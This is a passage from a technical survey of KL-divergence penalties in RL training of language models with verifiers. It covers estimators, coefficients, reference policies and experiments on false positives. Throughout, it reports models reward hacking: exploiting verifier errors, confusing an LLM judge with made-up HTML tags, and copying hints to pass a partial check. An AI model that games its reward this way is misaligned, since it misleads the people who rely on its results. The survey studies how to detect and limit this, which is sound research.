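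Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), based on the square root of the chi-squared divergence from a trusted policy. In the heavy-tailed example, that square root is one million, so the penalty would not miss the shift. The case for it rests on the correlation r between the measured reward and the true one under the trusted policy. Expressing both rewards in standard deviations, one can split the measured reward into r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error of size √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of a unit-sized error by at most √χ². Therefore

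true gain ≥ (1/r) · [measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

This bound can be informative for verifiers. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses to a prompt pass the verifier and a tenth of those are false positives, so r is about 0.95. A policy whose responses always pass, with the same proportion of false positives, has a χ² of 99. The bound guarantees that at least 68% of its responses are correct, and 90% actually are. A policy that produces only false positives has a χ² of 999, and the bound correctly guarantees nothing.

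KL also separates those two policies, which are 4.61 and 6.91 nats from the reference. The chain rule gives KL a guarantee as well. A policy that always passes must move at least 4.61 nats on this prompt, and any divergence beyond that comes from changing which accepted responses it gives. If the limit is 0.1 nats above this minimum, the share of false positives can rise from 10% to at most 26%. For a 0/1 verifier, χ² therefore has no obvious advantage. Both guarantees require a separate limit for each prompt, based on its pass rate and its false positives. A single χ² limit of 99 for all prompts would permit the same takeover as a single KL limit of 4.61 nats.

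### Whether any penalty strength works

A useful penalty has to be weak enough to allow real improvement and strong enough to make hacking unprofitable. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked whether any strength meets both conditions in four small gridworlds. In each they trained a safe policy and then froze it, trained a second policy on the flawed reward, and trained a third, the "oracle", on the true reward. If J is the measured reward and D the distance from the frozen policy, a penalty of strength λ prefers the oracle to both others when

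λ · D(oracle) < J(oracle) − J(frozen)

λ · [D(hacking) − D(oracle)] > J(hacking) − J(oracle)

Often no λ satisfied both conditions. In one gridworld, diamonds are worth 1 point and rocks lose 1, but flipping a switch makes each rock worth 10. No λ worked in that gridworld in any of ten runs, with either KL or √χ². Results in the other three gridworlds depended on how Opryshko and colleagues converted the learned values into policies. With mostly greedy policies, some λ worked in 0% to 50% of runs for KL and in 30% to 60% for √χ². With softer policies, both penalties worked every time in one gridworld and never in the other two. The test only ranked three finished policies and did not train any policy with the penalty, and gridworlds are very different from language models.

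A 0/1 verifier removes one of the difficulties, because hacking gets no more reward than solving the problem. The second condition then only requires the hacking policy to be further from the reference than the correct one. On a single prompt, this holds whenever the reference gives correct answers more often than false positives. In the example above, a policy that always answers correctly is 4.71 nats from the reference, and one that always produces false positives is 6.91 nats away, so any positive β favours the correct policy, though a small β does so only weakly. If the reference never solves a problem, the penalty cannot favour a correct policy over a hacking one.

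### When false positives take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the conditions under which false positives gain on correct answers during training. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response as well as some incorrect ones, and that training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate in very small steps. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of accepted responses that are false positives. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, false positives and rejected responses. Then q grows exactly when

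(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours false positives over correct responses. This might happen if a model learned a confident style that helps bad arguments more than good ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q. False positives can therefore reinforce their own growth, because the more common they are among accepted responses, the more they contribute to the next update.

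In the simplest case, with one prompt, three possible responses and a separate adjustable score for each response, training raises the ratio of false positives to correct answers whenever false positives are already more common. In a real network, the outcome also depends on how the responses share weights.

The model can improve even while q rises, if the pass rate rises fast enough. Suppose the pass rate is 60% and 30% of accepted responses are false positives (q = 30%). If the pass rate rises by one percentage point, correct responses become less common only if q rises by more than about 1.2 points. Moya and colleagues simulated this with eight prompts and a starting pass rate of two thirds. When false positives made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, accuracy rose throughout training. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

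The features of the *rejected* responses also affected the outcome. In a further test that changed only these features and kept the starting share at 30%, accuracy rose throughout, fell late or fell early. A pass rate and an estimated false positive rate are therefore not enough to predict whether training will amplify the errors.

### Why a KL penalty cannot guarantee a correction

Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the verifier's records can guarantee fewer false positives without losing correct responses. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, model and random choices. In the first, one group of accepted responses is correct and another is wrong. In the second, the first group is wrong and the other is correct. The verifier accepts both groups in both worlds, so the training records are identical, and any method that relies on them makes the same updates. An update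 that reduces only false positives in the first world therefore reduces only correct responses in the second.

The proof covers any KL penalty whose reference policy is the same in both worlds. It rules out a guarantee for every pattern of errors, but a penalty may still work well on a particular task. For example, someone who knows that correct proofs rarely contain invented symbols has information that isn't in the verifier's records.

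A KL penalty does provide a weaker guarantee. If training starts at the fixed reference and follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective, the divergence cannot exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the starting pass rate. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of a false positive can change. With p₀ = 50% and β = 0.1, the divergence could reach 5 nats, which is too large for the inequality to give a useful limit. Guaranteeing in advance that the probability changes by no more than 10 percentage points would require a β of 25. With that β, the optimal policy would raise the pass rate from 50% to only 51%.

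This guarantee also limits the size of the change but not its direction. If the reference often produces false positives, a policy that stays close to it will too. Moya and colleagues give an example with two accepted responses, in which a related penalty restores the ratio of their probabilities under the reference. If training has already made the policy more accurate than the reference, the penalty makes it less accurate again.

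### Errors that many prompts share

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues encountered this problem in an experiment. They trained a very small transformer, with about 100,000 weights, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The model could give only 100 different answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. On each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied the number of problems on which the verifier accepted the *same* wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing its overall error rate.

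Before training, false positives made up an average of 12.8% of accepted responses. After training without a KL penalty, this share fell to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0%, and accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% when the wrong answers differed.

The difference arises because all the problems share the same weights. If the verifier wrongly accepts the answer "17" on only one of the 64 problems, it rejects "17" on the other 63, and each of their updates makes that answer a little less likely on every problem. If it accepts "17" on all 64, every update can make that answer more likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

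The average over ten runs was 16.0%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting level. When the learning rate was tripled, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. GRPO with groups of eight produced a similar rise. Problems that accepted different wrong answers differed from problems that accepted the same one at every learning rate where training converged, but whether hacking ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate.

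Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty in the case where the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. At β = 0.3, the penalty increased hacking. The share of false positives returned to the base model's level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training without the penalty had been removing the false positives, and the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference's mixture of right and wrong accepted answers, as the formula for the optimal policy under the penalty predicts.

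Part of the lost accuracy probably came from answers that the verifier rejected, because at β = 0.3 the optimal policy raises a 1% pass rate to only 22%. Where training amplifies a shared error, the pull towards the reference should reduce hacking. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on whether the reference's mixture is better than the one training would reach without the penalty, which engineers usually don't know in advance.

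### A penalty against an unreliable judge

Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty with two kinds of verifier, training Qwen2.5 language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One verifier compared the final answer with the correct one by a fixed rule. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Both setups also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives true accuracy on test problems, in per cent.

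| | Fixed rule, 0.5B model | Fixed rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. This is the best evidence here that a KL penalty can stop reward hacking in practice, although the larger model's results come without any measure of variation between runs.

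The penalty may have worked because of the kind of hacking involved. Ackermann and colleagues saw models confuse the judge by adding many brackets and made-up HTML tags. The starting model would rarely write these, so a policy that constantly does is far from the reference, while one that only solves more problems can stay closer. In the multiplication experiment, the base model already made the errors that the verifier accepted, and the penalty preserved them.

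The *gradient penalty* in the last row subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient and doesn't measure distance from a reference. It favours policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a narrow peak in the measured reward is likely to be an error. The method beat the KL penalty in all four columns, so there are other ways to limit exploitation of a judge's errors than staying close to the reference, and this one worked better here.

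A gradient penalty is still subject to the limit that Moya and colleagues proved. If a verifier accepted everything, the gradient would be zero and the penalty would do nothing. In one of their simulations with a small neural network, false positives became more common both with and without the penalty.

### Checking some of the accepted responses

The verifier's records don't distinguish correct responses from false positives, so Moya and colleagues add *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. Their method uses the audited responses to estimate which change in the weights would make false positives more likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate, then subtracts the rest from the update. A fall in false positives then has to come with an equal rise in correct responses, at least for a small step.

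The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that the model can cheat on. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. Each prompt includes a hint with an incorrect beginning and the right last pair, so copying the hint always passes. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers.

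| | Passes the verifier | Correct | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The quarter-audit runs needed an average of 72 correctness labels each, compared with 293 for full audits. A simpler version, which skips the step that protects the pass rate, learned more slowly at first but ended with slightly higher accuracy.

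These runs used no KL penalty. Going from 39.1% to 97.2% false positives requires a divergence of at least 0.80 nats from the starting model, and going from 30.5% to 97.2% correct requires at least 1.04. A KL limit tight enough to rule out that rise in false positives would therefore have ruled out the rise to 97.2% correct as well.

The task is artificial, and its correctness labels are perfect and take no effort to obtain. In mathematics, an audit might require a specialist to read a long derivation, as in the false-positive review by Rao and colleagues. When only a few labels are available, it matters which errors they uncover. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing one wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing a different wrong answer from each problem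 led to 90.9%. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so the training curves would not have shown which repair was better.

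## How training runs estimate and limit the divergence

The divergence in a training log is always an estimate, because no program can sum over every possible response. Engineers choose how to calculate the estimate, where to apply the penalty, and which coefficient and reference model to use. Two runs with the same coefficient can behave very differently if the other choices differ.

### Reading KL from samples

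A training program takes the tokens the policy has just sampled and looks up each one's probability under the policy π and the reference ρ. It then puts the ratio r = ρ/π into a formula. John Schulman, first author of the TRPO paper, described three such formulas in a 2020 blog post:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

Suppose X and Y are the only possible next tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference gives X 0.25 and Y 0.75.

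| Sampled token | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Y | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats. k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, so its average is correct, but it is negative for any token that the policy produces less often than the reference does. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples and keeps the total from being negative. k2 is also never negative, but its average differs slightly from the true divergence.

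k3 has a reputation for low variance, and in this example its two values are closer together than k1's. That advantage can disappear once a policy has learned a rare success. Suppose one token decides the verdict, and training has raised the probability of the right token from 1% to 99.9%. The true divergence is 4.59 nats. k3 is 3.61 for the right token and 982 for the wrong one, which the policy now samples once in a thousand attempts. A batch without that failure underestimates the divergence by about a fifth, and a small batch that contains it overestimates the divergence enormously. k1 is 4.60 for the right token, which is almost exactly correct.

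### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

A penalty changes the policy through its gradient, and an estimator with the right average value can still have the wrong gradient. When the model's weights change, the estimate for each sampled token changes, and so does the chance of sampling that token. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the full gradient of an estimator k as

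∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ln π(y)]

Training programs usually compute only one of these two terms. If the estimate is part of the loss, as in GRPO, the program differentiates it and gets the first term. Programs that subtract the estimate from the reward treat it as a fixed number and get the second term.

For k1, the first term is the average of ∇ln π(y), which is always zero because probabilities sum to 1. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise without moving the policy towards the reference on average. For k3, both terms matter, so putting it only in the reward or only in the loss gives the wrong gradient.

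The table gives the average pull back towards the reference when a single adjustable score s sets the probability of X, with π(X) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The first column uses the example above. In the second, X is a success whose probability training has raised from 1% to 90%.

| | X from 0.25 to 0.5 | X from 0.01 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of D(new‖reference) | 0.275 | 0.61 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.275 | 0.61 |
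| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.275 | 0.61 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.250 | 0.89 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.025 | −0.28 |

k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, D(reference‖new). k3 in the reward can have the wrong sign, so that the penalty pushes the policy *away* from the reference. In the second column, k3 is 3.5 for the success and 6.6 for the failure that the policy has nearly abandoned. Subtracting these numbers from the reward punishes the failure more, which makes it rarer still.

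Zhang and Ba (*EMA Policy Gradient*, 2026) point out that none of the three estimators gives both the right value and the right gradient when used in the loss. They fix this by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the policy's probability for the token to a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio always equals 1, but differentiating it restores the missing gradient term. They note that DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) uses a similar correction.

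For responses of more than one token, a penalty in the loss also does not account for how each token affects the divergence at later tokens. In the two-token example near the start, the second token's divergence was 0.10 nats after X and zero after Y. A penalty in the reward discourages X for leading to that divergence, but a penalty in the loss does not. k2 in the loss is therefore correct for a single token but not for a whole response.

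Researchers disagree about whether this omission is a fault. Shah and colleagues treat the divergence of the whole response as the intended target. Zhang and Ba prefer to penalise each token only for its own divergence, because otherwise every early token in a long chain of reasoning would also be penalised for the divergence of thousands of later ones.

### Which placements trained stably

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. They drew five responses per problem and used fresh samples for every update.

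| Penalty | Average gradient for the whole response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several coefficients |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| k3 in the loss | Wrong, but pulls each token towards the reference | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

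Some of the gain from using k1 in the reward may come from a weaker pull toward the reference model rather than from the correct gradient. The two penalties pull with different strengths at the same β, and a smaller β gave higher accuracy with either one. The model trained with k3 in the loss also stayed closer to the reference, as measured by D(reference‖new). Comparing the two methods at equal divergence would separate these explanations.

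Shah and colleagues also tested putting the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. Used this way, k3 did better than in the loss alone and scored highest of all the versions on the science questions. Since the estimator was the same, the result supports their view that the gradient matters.

Large training systems often generate responses with a copy of the model that is several updates old. None of the four versions of the KL penalty (k1 or k3, in the reward or in the loss) then has an exact gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown puzzles with β = 0.005 and staleness settings of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but became unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on mathematics. A small penalty can therefore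 help when the samples are stale, even though its gradient is inexact.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports the opposite result, that putting the KL penalty in the reward made all three of its Qwen3 models collapse. This may be because the Qwen3 runs used GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, while Shah and colleagues used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which do not.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small KL penalty very large. If all 16 responses in a group pass the verifier, their rewards differ only by β times their estimated divergences, and β cancels in the division. A coefficient of 0.0001 then has the same effect on that group as a coefficient of 1. Groups that would otherwise contribute nothing produce full-strength updates driven by noise in the KL estimate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* makes the related point that the penalty distorts the group's mean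 and standard deviation, which changes what GRPO optimises.

The paper's own method calculates GRPO's scores from the verdicts alone, then subtracts from each token's score β times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. This accounts for the later divergence that a penalty in the loss leaves out, without changing how GRPO compares the responses.

### Less noisy estimates

k1 depends on which token the policy happened to sample. In the X and Y example, it is either 0.693 or −0.405, although the program knows both probabilities and could compute the exact answer of 0.144. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this information. At each position in a sampled response, their estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, then adds up the results. The only randomness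 left comes from the sampled prefixes. They prove that the average is correct, that the estimate is never negative and that its variance is no higher than k1's.

They tested the estimator on GPT-2 after DPO training to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each.

| One response per prompt | Mean estimate, nats | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
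| k3 formula, applied to whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact next-token divergences | 6.76 | 0.11 |

A reduction from 0.16 to 0.11 has about the same effect as doubling the number of samples. The k3 formula performed far worse because the trained model still occasionally wrote negative reviews, which the original model wrote much more often. For those reviews, the ratio r was huge, and numerical problems also biased the average. Training libraries apply k3 to one token at a time, where such extreme ratios should be less common.

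The better estimates also helped during training. Amini and colleagues ran reinforcement learning five times with each gradient estimator, and reward and divergence varied much more across the runs with k1's estimator. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, using coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models with the highest reward for their level of divergence, 76% were trained with the less noisy estimator. These experiments used a small model and a learned reward, so the benefit could differ for RLVR.

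The exact calculation adds little computing time, but using it in the loss requires storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Modern vocabularies contain 130,000 tokens or more. Zhang and Ba therefore compute the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens, usually 32 of them, and sample one other token to estimate the rest. In their experiments, leaving out the sampled token made almost no difference.

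### What the logged average hides

The average KL divergence doesn't show which prompts the policy has shifted on, even if the estimate is exact. If the policy shifts by 2.8 nats on 5% of prompts and not at all on the others, the average is 0.05 × 2.8 = 0.14 nats, the same as if it had shifted by 0.14 nats on every prompt.

A shift of 2.8 nats is enough to raise a prompt's pass rate from 1/16 to 1, whether the accepted responses are correct or false positives. If the shift is instead 0.14 nats on every prompt, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any behaviour to 26 percentage points on each one.

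The average also varies between batches. With 32 randomly chosen prompts in a batch, about one batch in five would contain none of the affected prompts and have zero divergence. Another third would contain exactly one and average 0.09 nats. An engineer who saw occasional jumps to 0.2 or 0.3 might dismiss them as noise.

Most training programs estimate the divergence for each response before averaging, so they could record it separately for prompts with low, medium and high starting pass rates. This would show whether hard prompts account for most of the divergence. Recording the largest values would also help, although with k3 a single token that the policy now rarely produces can make the estimate very large if it happens to be sampled.

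### Published coefficients

OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) on a learned reward minus 0.02 times k1. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO in 2024, used k3 in the loss with a coefficient of 0.04. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that reasoning models are often trained with the penalty in the loss so that it does not penalize long responses. DeepSeek-R1 lowered the coefficient to 0.001 in 2025 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

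DAPO dropped the KL penalty in 2025. According to Shah and colleagues, its developers wanted to let the model explore more freely and to save memory, since a run without the penalty needs no reference model. With an answer-matching verifier, there is also no learned reward model for the policy to exploit.

NVIDIA's ProRL, also from 2025, kept the KL penalty for a run of thousands of steps. Its developers argued that their starting model could already write long chains of reasoning worth preserving. The penalty can dominate the updates as the policy moves away from the reference, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser. *BroRL* continued training the resulting model.

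According to the DeepSeek-V3.2 report, DeepSeek kept a KL penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Zhang and Ba also cite Moonshot AI's Kimi as a large training run that kept the penalty.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) present CANOPY, a method for training agents that write and run code over many steps. They used a coefficient of 0.0001 for tasks in simulated phone and web applications, and 0.01 for repairing real software.

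| Recipe | Coefficient β | Where the penalty enters |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.02 | Reward |
| DeepSeekMath, 2024 | 0.04 | Loss |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 0.001 | Loss |
| DAPO, 2025 | 0 | None |
| CANOPY, applications, 2026 | 0.0001 | Loss |
| CANOPY, software repair, 2026 | 0.01 | Loss |

InstructGPT's coefficient can't be compared with the others because its learned reward model has its own scale. With a 0/1 reward, none of the other coefficients would stop a policy from learning a rare success if training reached its optimum. At that optimum, a correct KL penalty with β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of passing by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so a policy that initially passed one time in a million would pass almost every time. With k3 in the loss, if one token determines whether the answer passes and the program does not rescale rewards, the optimal policy on a hard prompt fails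 about 4% of the time at β = 0.04 and about 0.1% at β = 0.001.

The penalties in these recipes therefore affect how training reaches the optimum much more than where the optimum is. They can slow changes to the policy, counter some of the noise, and preserve alternatives that earn equal reward.

Comparing these recipes doesn't show which coefficient works best, because each recipe also changed other things. The coefficient fell by a factor of 40 between DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, but the model, the response length and the handling of the reference model also changed. DAPO removed the penalty, but it also loosened the upper clipping limit, discarded groups whose responses all received the same verdict, and changed how the loss averages over tokens. Its results show that a run can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing the penalty caused the improvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and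 Google publish few of these details about their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from open models and academic experiments.

### Runs with and without a penalty

Two of the 2026 papers test the same recipe with and without a penalty in the loss. The mathematics scores below are pass@16, averaged over the six benchmarks in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. The scores on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated applications, are the percentage of tasks that CANOPY's agent completed.

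| | No penalty | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, AppWorld | 72.5 | 79.5 |

The penalty helped three of the models and hurt the largest one. The future-KL method scored 52.2, 66.6 and 72.6 on the three mathematics models, beating the ordinary penalty at the smallest and largest sizes but not at 4 billion parameters. The paper estimates error by resampling responses rather than repeating the training runs, so its estimates do not measure how much the results would change with a different random seed.

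On AppWorld, CANOPY had only 90 training tasks and used all of them in each of its 90 steps, with 32 attempts per task. The runs with and without the penalty were nearly identical for the first half of training. After about step 70, the entropy of the policy trained without the penalty collapsed to 0.038, compared with 0.217 for the policy trained with it. The run without the penalty stalled at 81.6% on 60 development tasks, while the run with it reached 87.3%.

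A coefficient of 0.0001 could matter late in training, even though a shift of 4.61 nats would reduce the reward by less than 0.0005. By then the agent succeeded on more than 99% of its attempts, so most groups had no rejected response and their only gradient came from the penalty. k3 in the loss also pulls especially hard on tokens that the policy has nearly stopped producing, which would help preserve variety. Pu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

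Pu and colleagues argue that recipes such as DAPO can omit the penalty because they have plenty of new problems, whereas an agent with few tasks has to repeat them many times. Shah and colleagues report a result that fits this view: a model trained with fresh samples on 15,000 generated code-reasoning problems did best with no penalty. The mathematics results fit less well, because all three Qwen3 models used the same collection of about 12,000 problems and only the largest did worse with the penalty.

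Removing the penalty from CANOPY lowered its AppWorld score by 7.0 points, but two other changes lowered it more. Splitting each batch into two updates, so that the second used slightly old samples, lowered it by 17.4 points. Reducing the group size from 32 to 8 lowered it by 16.4 points, although this also cut the total number of samples. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered it by 6.0 points. In these runs, then, the agent benefited from rare successes and large groups, and keeping each update close to the *previous* policy mattered more than penalizing divergence from the starting model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are less certain.

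### Fixed, moving and best-so-far references

A fixed reference becomes a worse guide as the policy improves, because the penalty keeps pulling towards an older and weaker model. Instead of replacing the reference at intervals, Zhang and Ba move it gradually. Each update replaces its weights with

η × (reference weights) + (1 − η) × (current weights)

With the recommended η of 0.99 and an update every 10 steps, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at each update. The logged divergence measures how far the reference lags behind the policy, so it can stay constant while the policy moves further from the starting model.

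Their analysis also shows that too large a coefficient can make such a penalty cause the instability it was meant to prevent. Suppose the reference updates at every step, and let α be the learning rate and λ a measure of how strongly a change in the weights affects the policy. Each step multiplies the existing lag by η − αβλ. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η for any direction in the weights, the lag in that direction changes sign and grows at every step.

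Zhang and Ba tested the moving reference on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 52.8%, compared with 50.3% with GRPO's fixed reference, and its success over 16 attempts also improved. Training all the model's weights without any penalty led to collapse. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, and the table gives average accuracy on seven question sets.

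| Reference and penalty | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Fixed, k3 | 31.2 |
| Moving, k3 | 34.8 |
| Moving, 32 most probable tokens, D(new‖reference) | 36.4 |
| Moving, 32 most probable tokens, D(reference‖new) | 42.3 |
| Moving, 32 most probable tokens, D(new‖reference) plus a term that favours variety | 42.5 |

The moving reference raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and changing how the penalty measured divergence added up to 7.7 more. D(reference‖new) beat D(new‖reference) by nearly six points until Zhang and Ba added the term that favours less probable tokens. This suggests the search agent needed more variety. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reported the opposite ranking in mathematics, so the better direction probably depends on the task.

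Zhang and Ba also compared their method with WARP, an earlier method that combines a moving reference with a penalty on the whole response. WARP reached only 10.6%, which they take as evidence for penalising tokens separately. But WARP is a separate method, so it may differ from theirs in more than where the penalty is applied.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, began to fall even though its training reward was still rising. They then went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model, and continued training with KL penalties of different strengths. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Using the k2 estimator instead of k3 did not change the pattern.

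A stronger penalty quickly reduced D(new‖reference) in these runs, but D(reference‖new) fell much more slowly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy was dropping solutions that the best checkpoint still used. They therefore designed ARMOR, which has no KL penalty, to preserve those solutions by adding one correct response from the reference to each training group. ARMOR also calculates the clipping ratio for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger increases for tokens that are likely under the reference. If the policy makes up 80% of the mixture, a token with a probability of 1% under the previous policy and 40% under the reference can rise to 3.2% before clipping applies, instead of 1.2%.

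With ARMOR, the average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% at DAPO's best checkpoint to 45.8%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. Adding only the correct responses prevented the decline, but the model improved further with the mixture. Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave better results than keeping the first one throughout.

ARMOR also keeps a problem for training only if the reference model produces a correct response, so it leaves out some of the hardest problems that DAPO would include. The main experiments do not separate the effect of this filter from that of the added responses. Some of the stability could therefore come from avoiding rare successes, although CANOPY did worse without its hardest tasks.

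When Huang and colleagues used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated quickly. CANOPY benefited from using its base model as a fixed reference. The difference may be due to timing, because CANOPY applied its very weak penalty from the first step, while Huang and colleagues introduced theirs after 140 steps of training without one. By then the policy had moved far from the base model, and pulling it back could undo what it had learned.
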